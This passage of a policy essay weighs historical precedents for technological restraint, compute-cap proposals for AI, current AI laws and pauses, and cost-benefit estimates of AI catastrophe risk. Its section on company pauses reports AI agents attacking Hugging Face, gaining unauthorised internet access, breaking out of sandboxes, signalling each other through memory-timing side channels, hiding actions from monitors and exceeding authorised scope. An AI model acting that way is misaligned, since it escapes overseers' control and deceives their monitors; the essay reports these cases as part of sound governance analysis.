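| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, many countries had the skills |
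| Visible activity | Only through publication | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Available substitute | Yes, safer experiments | Yes, within a few years | Partly, protection by an ally | Yes, nuclear weapons |
| Shared fear | Yes, among scientists | Yes | Yes | Not enough to stop the Soviet Union |
| Modest loss from stopping | Yes | Yes | For countries with strong allies | Yes for the United States, but not in Soviet eyes |

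Biological weapons had a substitute, and the United States lost little by giving them up, but that wasn't enough to make the treaty work because cheating was easy to hide. The DNA pause was also hard to check. It probably held because scientists want to publish their results, so an experiment that has to stay secret is of little use to them. A secret weapon can still be very useful to an army. Being able to detect cheating therefore matters most when people can benefit from cheating in secret.

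Shared fear can briefly create a political opportunity. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the shock of the atomic bomb made politicians take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Yet the Baruch Plan failed while that shock was still fresh. Both sides feared nuclear war, but Soviet leaders also feared falling permanently behind, since a treaty that freezes one country's lead imposes a loss only on the others.

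A simple game shows how fear changes the incentive to race. Two countries decide whether to build a dangerous technology, and building costs 1 unit. If only one country builds and nothing goes wrong, it takes 10 units from the other. But if either country builds, there is a probability $p$ of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units. Grace works through the case where $p$ is 50 percent. The expected gain from building alone is

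$$10(1-p)-10p-1=9-20p$$

This is positive if $p$ is below 45 percent, and in that case each country should build regardless of what the other does. Above 90 percent, neither should build even if the other does. Between 45 and 90 percent, each country does best by copying the other, so both can safely refrain if they trust each other, but both will build if they don't. Inspections are most valuable in this range.

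Grace made up the payoffs, and real catastrophes can be much worse. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 units instead of 10, the middle range would start at about 8 percent. Two governments that care a lot about survival could therefore have good reason to agree on restraint even if both think a catastrophe is unlikely. But a government that trusts its own engineers may estimate that $p$ is close to zero.

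Four cases can't prove that these five conditions are the right ones. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from a single case and about biases in the historical record. We can't know how many countries would have built a bomb during the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. I think visibility has the best support, because the biological weapons treaty lacked it and failed in the way one would expect.

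### When restraint costs more than it saves

Nuclear power is the most commonly cited example of too much caution. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution, even counting the major nuclear accidents. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023 while still burning coal. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because fossil fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

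Defenders of strict rules reply that these rules are part of the reason nuclear power is safe. The Chernobyl reactor, which had no full containment building, shows what can happen when standards are lower. Countries also had other reasons to build fewer reactors. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil crises than planners had expected, and natural gas became cheap. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Critics blame some of these costs on regulation, but inexperienced builders and poor project management also contributed.

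Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different decisions. It is reasonable to demand a containment building before a reactor starts up. But the harm from restraint depends on what people use instead, so closing a working reactor that already has a containment building is much harder to defend on safety grounds when coal will replace part of its output.

In medicine, the alternative may be no treatment at all. Grace notes that the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban's harm is hard to estimate because researchers still had no licensed vaccine almost twenty years after it ended, but it certainly didn't help them find one. Nobody can name the people an earlier vaccine would have saved, which makes it easy for a regulator to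 be too cautious.

### Did people want these technologies badly enough?

The usual objection to these precedents is that people gave up things they didn't much want, and it fits several of the cases well. The DNA pause was short and covered only some experiments. CFCs were a small business with replacements on the way. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Grace herself wonders whether biological weapons are simply not useful.

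Nuclear weapons are the best example of countries holding back from a technology that governments have wanted very badly. North Korea accepted decades of isolation and poverty to get them. But South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and dozens of countries with the necessary skills never built any. Human genetic modification may be another example, although nobody has yet shown that it would give a country much of an advantage.

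None of these technologies could have made a country ten times richer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that there is little historical record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because few if any have existed. It concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic impact, but finds no compelling reason to expect the delay to last several decades.

The closest precedent is probably the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its lead by banning skilled textile workers from emigrating and, later, by banning exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Britain had lifted both bans by 1843. Other countries had good reason to defeat the bans, because Britain wanted to keep the profits for itself.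 But they had no fear that cotton mills might kill everyone, as some people fear AI could.

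## What has been tried with AI, and has it changed anything?

Most detailed plans for restraining AI start with the specialised chips that anyone building frontier AI needs in enormous numbers. The need for these chips makes frontier AI harder to reproduce elsewhere than a cotton mill, whose design Samuel Slater could carry to America in his head.

### What makes AI governable?

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of AI chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and satellites can identify the data centres that hold them. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett at Mechanize who criticised MIRI's argument) adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few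 large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the technology.

Almost everything about AI except the chips is easy to copy. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind the Americans, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold every year.

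Governments would also have to find nearly all the chips. If they tracked 99 percent of ten million chips, the remaining 100,000 would still be enough to train a frontier model.

### How would a limit on training work?

Aguirre (2023), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on AI computing in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in 2025. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he would ban training any model with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as multiplications) or running one at more than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. A cluster working at that top speed would reach the training limit in $10^7$ seconds, or 116 days.

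Developers would have to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, together reach that speed.

The rules for counting compute matter because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would count the compute used for both. If the larger model took $9\times10^{26}$ FLOP and the smaller one $2\times10^{26}$, the smaller one would count as $1.1\times10^{27}$ and break the limit. But trial models that people look at and discard would not count, so a company could run a huge number of experiments and keep the best result.

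Aguirre would enforce the limit through the chips themselves. Each one would hold a secret cryptographic key, as many phones do, and use it to sign messages. This would allow several kinds of control:

- **Location.** No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip returns a signed message within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station that contacted it.
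- **Connections.** A chip would exchange data only with other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metering.** A chip would need new permission after a set amount of computing. Withholding permission would switch the model off.
- **Proof of training.** The chips would produce a signed record of the code, data and computing that went into a model.

Aguirre suggests that the United States begin by telling every company that uses American chips to stop training runs above the limit. The US government would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't do the same. Within about a year, American regulators would register large training runs and chip makers would add the controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would send data directly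 to the agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

He admits that the limit is too high to prevent artificial general intelligence. To discourage developers from building it, he would make them liable for any harm from a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous, even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was safe or lacked one of the three properties. Self-driving cars, protein models and most of today's chatbots would remain legal. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback.

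Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a much stricter agreement led by the United States and China:

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting or monitoring of training starts at | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Ban on training above | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Largest cluster without special checks | About 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
| Limit on running today's models | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second | None |
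| Limits on research into better algorithms | Not part of the caps | Yes |

They would ban training runs above a limit that is a thousandth of Aguirre's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so the ban would stop anyone from training another model like it. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

The limit of 16 chips is consistent with this. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so 16 of them running at half capacity would take four years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP.

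### Where could the limit fail?

Better algorithms would undermine either version. If efficiency triples each year, a model that now takes $10^{27}$ FLOP will take $10^{24}$ in a little over six years. With a 60-fold gain each year, the same drop would take about 20 months. Aguirre concedes that the limit would have to fall over time and might eventually become irrelevant.

This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how such checks might work but leaves open which research to prohibit. Choosing is difficult because much of the research that makes AI more efficient also makes it cheaper and more useful for harmless work. Interviews would reveal less once AI could do the research.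 METR found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, which suggests there may not be much time to use them.

A limit has to apply before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, nobody could prove that they had deleted every copy, and governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. Companies may also learn to train a single model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors check. Barnett thinks we may not recognise the point of no return until we have passed it.

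Barnett and Aguirre disagree about how ready the technology is. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of his controls, while Barnett says that monitoring must advance well beyond prototypes before it can withstand an attack by a government. Both could be right, because stopping a company from breaking its licence is much easier than stopping a state that owns the chips and can take them apart.

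Barnett therefore recommends some more modest steps that would make a later halt possible. Governments would locate existing chips, require location checks on new ones, keep chip-making equipment from spreading, and make developers report their models' capabilities. Most of this would be useful even without a halt, because a government that wanted to slow AI a little, or to require certain safety methods, would also need to know who was training which models.

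So far, governments have mostly used computing thresholds to decide who has to file reports.

### What has anyone actually done?

| Measure | Who has to comply | Penalty for a breach | Visible effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Most large developers signed a code of practice |
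| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Up to $1 million per violation | Published safety frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Too early, since it applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois employment law | Employers that use AI | Discrimination claims | Little reason to expect any on frontier development |
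| US chip export controls | Sellers of advanced chips | Fines and prison | Chinese companies have fewer of the best chips |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | None in law | Anthropic withdrew it |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | None in law | Short stops and stronger security |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | None in law | Independent findings and some repairs |
| White House accord | Six companies | None in law | A presidential appointment |
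| US–China dialogue | Two governments | None | More meetings |

### Laws that make developers report

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, fine developers and order a model off the market. The strictest duties apply to developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, who must assess severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights.

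Developers started to respond before the Commission could fine anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Commission's code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. But Aguirre points out that the law exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies and doesn't prohibit superintelligence. It also applies mainly when a developer offers a model in the EU, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

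California's law deals with this more directly. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports. Developers had to start registering there in November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

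An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. The law could change how employers use AI, but it gives developers little reason to build frontier models differently.

The state fines are tiny for the largest companies. If OpenAI's annual revenue is near $70 billion, it takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be about $2.1 billion. State laws therefore have to work mainly through publicity, lawsuits and the fear of stricter rules.

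None of these laws limits how fast a company can improve its models. Governments could still use them to learn when a limit was necessary, if the laws required companies to report the right information. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest several figures that governments could collect in confidence, including how often AI systems evade a company's controls, how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and how they divide their computing power. Confidential reports would partly answer Anthropic's argument that publishing METR's evidence would help competitors go faster.

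### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This is the only measure in the table that directly limits how much computing power a developer can get, though it applies just to America's rivals. It has made good chips scarcer and more expensive in China. Chinese models are still close to American ones, but nobody knows how close they would be without the controls.

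Chinese companies have also found ways around the export controls, including smuggling chips in and renting chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration tried to stop the renting. Sellers now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

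American policy is inconsistent. That same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chips. A plan like Aguirre's would need much steadier enforcement, and it would have to apply to American companies too.

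### Company pledges and pauses

Anthropic's clearest commitment to stop was its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Less than nine months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, the kind of acceleration that might have called for a pause.

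OpenAI made no such promise, but after the attack on Hugging Face it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring of agents. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

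These precautions did not stop an OpenAI model from using a configuration error to get limited internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways by using previously unknown software flaws. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes agents in separate environments passing information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

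OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. This is the clearest change in a developer's behaviour so far, and it makes a repeat of the July attack less likely, though it is hard for outsiders to judge by how much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the two groups had not verified this.

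OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But by early December, reviewers were testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision was worthwhile because it kept one unreliable model from the public, but it did not slow the release of new models much.

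OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. They allowed time for specific repairs but were not intended to give society time to adapt.

### Pacing the frontier and the White House accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate on the pace of progress. Eventually, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

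Embedded evaluators have already been useful. Without METR's staff at Anthropic, the public would know far less about how much AI research has sped up, and the review at OpenAI led to repairs. But little of this is due to Amodei's essay, because METR's staff arrived at Anthropic a month before he published it, and the OpenAI review was a pilot from earlier in 2026. Evaluators also can't order a company to stop, and a company can end their access or redact their findings.

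In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes legally requiring the largest AI developers to undergo safety audits, disclose alarming incidents even when they cause no harm, and accept embedded evaluators. The legal requirement would keep the evaluators in place when their findings became inconvenient.

The second step is harder because companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and would probably need government approval. METR's estimate for October showed no sign that Anthropic was slowing down, though that was only a few weeks after the essay.

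Trump chose a weaker arrangement. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could become a real check if the companies can't choose lenient ones and the auditors publish their findings. Five days after signing the accord, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

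### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports the White House's account, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both points. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

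The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts, and neither account mentions inspections. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would be a broader promise.

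On the same day, Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI. The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. The reporting laws in California and New York could help with the first step, although companies report to state officials under those laws, not to the people who would talk to Beijing.

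Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep racing. The talks have not visibly changed what either country builds. They could still prepare for a stricter agreement if, as Barnett suggests, the governments began telling each other where their large data centres are and what their models can do.

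### Competitors, broken promises and incumbents

Many people object that restraint is pointless because competitors won't stop. Scher and colleagues partly agree. If only the United States paused, it would soon lose its six-month lead over China. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A short pause gives up much less of a lead. OpenAI's 11-day pause equaled about 6 percent of a six-month lead, and it produced security improvements that also make the company's models harder to steal. The same pause would use up a larger share of a lead over another American company that is only weeks behind. A law that applied to all American companies would remove that problem within the country, and Aguirre's conditional pause is meant to do the same between countries. But his plan works only if both governments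 believe superintelligence is so dangerous that they should give up pursuing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

Anthropic's withdrawn pledge is good evidence for a second objection, that companies break voluntary promises when keeping them would hurt the business. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that companies sometimes stop without being forced to. OpenAI may have paused because a failure had already happened and further break-ins could have brought lawsuits and regulation. A company has much less reason to stop for a danger that is uncertain or would mostly harm other people, so voluntary action is least reliable for the risks that most worry advocates of a halt.

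Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. The new American chip rule does this openly, by letting an American cloud company open a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a local competitor needs. Barnett's suggestion that small buyers rent chips instead of owning them would bring more business to the largest cloud providers. A limit on training might preserve the current ranking of companies, especially if it let the leading companies keep running models that nobody else could legally train.

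Thresholds avoid some of this. California's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them. A limit on training could help smaller companies, because the richest ones could no longer win by spending more on computing. Scher and colleagues add that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than any licence would.

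That reply works only for someone who expects superintelligence. For everyone else, Aguirre suggests publicly owned AI and a national fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. He expects the already powerful companies to resist.

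## How large an effort is justified while experts disagree?

Every way of redirecting AI costs something, from the salaries of a few evaluators to the economic growth lost during a halt. Economists have a standard way of deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths, and some have applied it to AI.

### A price for a small risk of death

An effort is worth making if

$$p\times f\times L>C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a catastrophe without the effort, $f$ is the fraction of that probability that the effort removes, $L$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and $C$ is the cost of the effort, including any benefits that people forgo.

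To put a number on $L$, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the sum for which anyone would sell their life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and that some effort would remove a fifth of that risk. Each American's chance of dying would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $20,000. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the effort would be worth up to 2.4 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

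The same formula gives the probability at which an effort breaks even, $p=C/(f\times L)$. The shares of risk removed in these examples are invented:

| Cost each year for ten years | Total cost per American | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | $850 | 5% | 0.17% |
| 1% of GDP | $8,500 | 20% | 0.43% |
| 10% of GDP | $85,000 | 50% | 1.7% |

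The largest effort has to be better than the middle one, not just better than doing nothing. It costs $76,500 more and removes another 30 percent of the risk, so it's the best of the three only if the probability is above about 2.6 percent. These figures count only Americans alive now, and counting foreigners or future generations would lower all of them.

### Jones's estimate and a problem with it

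*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the best-known calculation of this kind. It starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. Americans gave up economic activity worth 4 percent of GDP to limit the disease. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

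He then uses the $10 million figure to value avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones also built a model to find the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The best amount is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

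The model's results, at least in the draft of March 2025, are much too high given its assumptions. Under those assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person but would cost $85,000. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 1 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP is about right if the risk is 10 percent.

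Jones's most important assumption is how much risk the money removes, and he has no data on it. In his formula, the first $29 billion, or 0.1 percent of a year's GDP, would remove only 0.07 percent of the removable risk, which seems too pessimistic. That money could pay for basic precautions such as protecting model weights from theft, while the last trillion dollars might achieve almost nothing. A 1 percent risk could therefore justify many cheap precautions without justifying spending close to 16 percent of GDP.

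In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that at a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. But their comparison assumes that the payment removes the risk completely and that the survivors enjoy an economy growing 30 percent a year, and real programmes offer neither. They also attribute the 1 percent estimate to Yann LeCun, the sceptic about language models, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01 percent.

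### How much do people spend now?

Estimates of actual spending on AI safety are rough, but all of them are a tiny fraction of what Jones said could be justified. A DT Next newspaper column about his paper puts one spending figure at 0.03 percent of that amount. If the amount is 1 percent of American GDP, or about $290 billion, the figure is around $90 million a year. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that spending is more than a thousand times too low, which would put it below $290 million by the same benchmark.

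The error in Jones's model doesn't justify these budgets. Spending $290 million a year for ten years costs each American about $8.50 in total. If the risk is 1 percent, that spending pays for itself by removing one part in 12,000 of that risk.

However, the total depends heavily on what counts as safety. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the agents do, which probably costs far more than $290 million a year if the company applies it widely. Some of that work also makes products more reliable, so OpenAI might do it even if nobody feared a catastrophe. A government that wanted to raise spending would get the most from work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent evaluations and research they can't sell.

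### Does anyone know the probability?

All of these calculations need a value for $p$. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate good enough for governments to use. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class, but human extinction by AI has no reference class because nothing like it has happened.

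People can sometimes estimate the chance of an unprecedented event from a reliable model, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy world agriculture. There is no comparable model for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them.

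That leaves personal judgment, and a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust it. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

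In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the related complaint that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

These are good reasons to distrust any particular number, but governments still have to decide what to do. One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk is also a judgment about probabilities. In the example above, a government that rejects the effort costing 1 percent of GDP is acting as if the risk were below 0.43 percent, unless it doubts the effort would work or objects to it on principle.

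Narayanan and Kapoor object on principle to a state limiting people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the limit. This is a strong argument against banning open models or halting AI development, but a much weaker one against paying for research or better defences, which restrict nobody. A government could accept their objection and still spend many times more on such work than anyone does today.

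### How widely do the estimates vary?

| Respondents | Year | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
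| AI experts | 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 70% |

The tournament participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more.

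The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about an event that kills dozens of people, whereas in 2022 they were much less worried than experts about extinction. The surveys had different participants, but the results suggest that the groups disagree mainly about whether AI could kill everyone, not about whether it will do serious harm.

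Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event almost the same question as the 2023 survey of researchers. The audience's median was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median, probably in large part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such events. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder version of the same bias among researchers, who often enter the field because they believe that AI will change the world.

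In the 2023 survey, the researchers' average answer was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because some of them gave very high answers. Someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the average in a cost-benefit calculation, while someone who thinks the highest answers come from a few unreliable people should use a figure closer to the median. For the most expensive policies, this choice can affect the result as much as any economic assumption.

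Named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, roughly 10,000 times LeCun's figure. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton said 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said nobody knows how to estimate the chance (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

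Researchers may agree more about policy than about probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who thinks the risk is 3 percent and someone who thinks it is 30 percent could agree on this, because both can find a slowdown worthwhile. The survey doesn't show that a slowdown would work.

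### What would delay cost?

The accelerationist's main objection is that $C$ is enormous. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes GDP 8.3 percent higher by 2030. If a ten-year halt cost people that gain every year, the total would be about $70,000 per person. A halt that halved the risk would then break even at a probability of 1.4 percent. In their extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, and the break-even probability is 5.4 percent. These costs are on the high side, because people could keep finding uses for existing models during a halt.

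GDP leaves out much of what people hope to get from AI, especially in medicine. Dean Ball fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to bans on AI progress in biomedicine. The skills that could help someone design a dangerous virus are also needed to develop the new treatments he expects soon. A narrower restriction, such as screening orders for genetic material, would block fewer of those treatments.

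Nick Bostrom makes the most radical version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger. He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

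In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

Someone who cares only about the expected number of years they will live should prefer launching superintelligence to never having it, as long as the risk from the launch is below about 97 percent.

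The acceptable risk of 97 percent depends on the 1,400 years. It would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence extended life by only 20 years. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan, and his later calculations allow for this.

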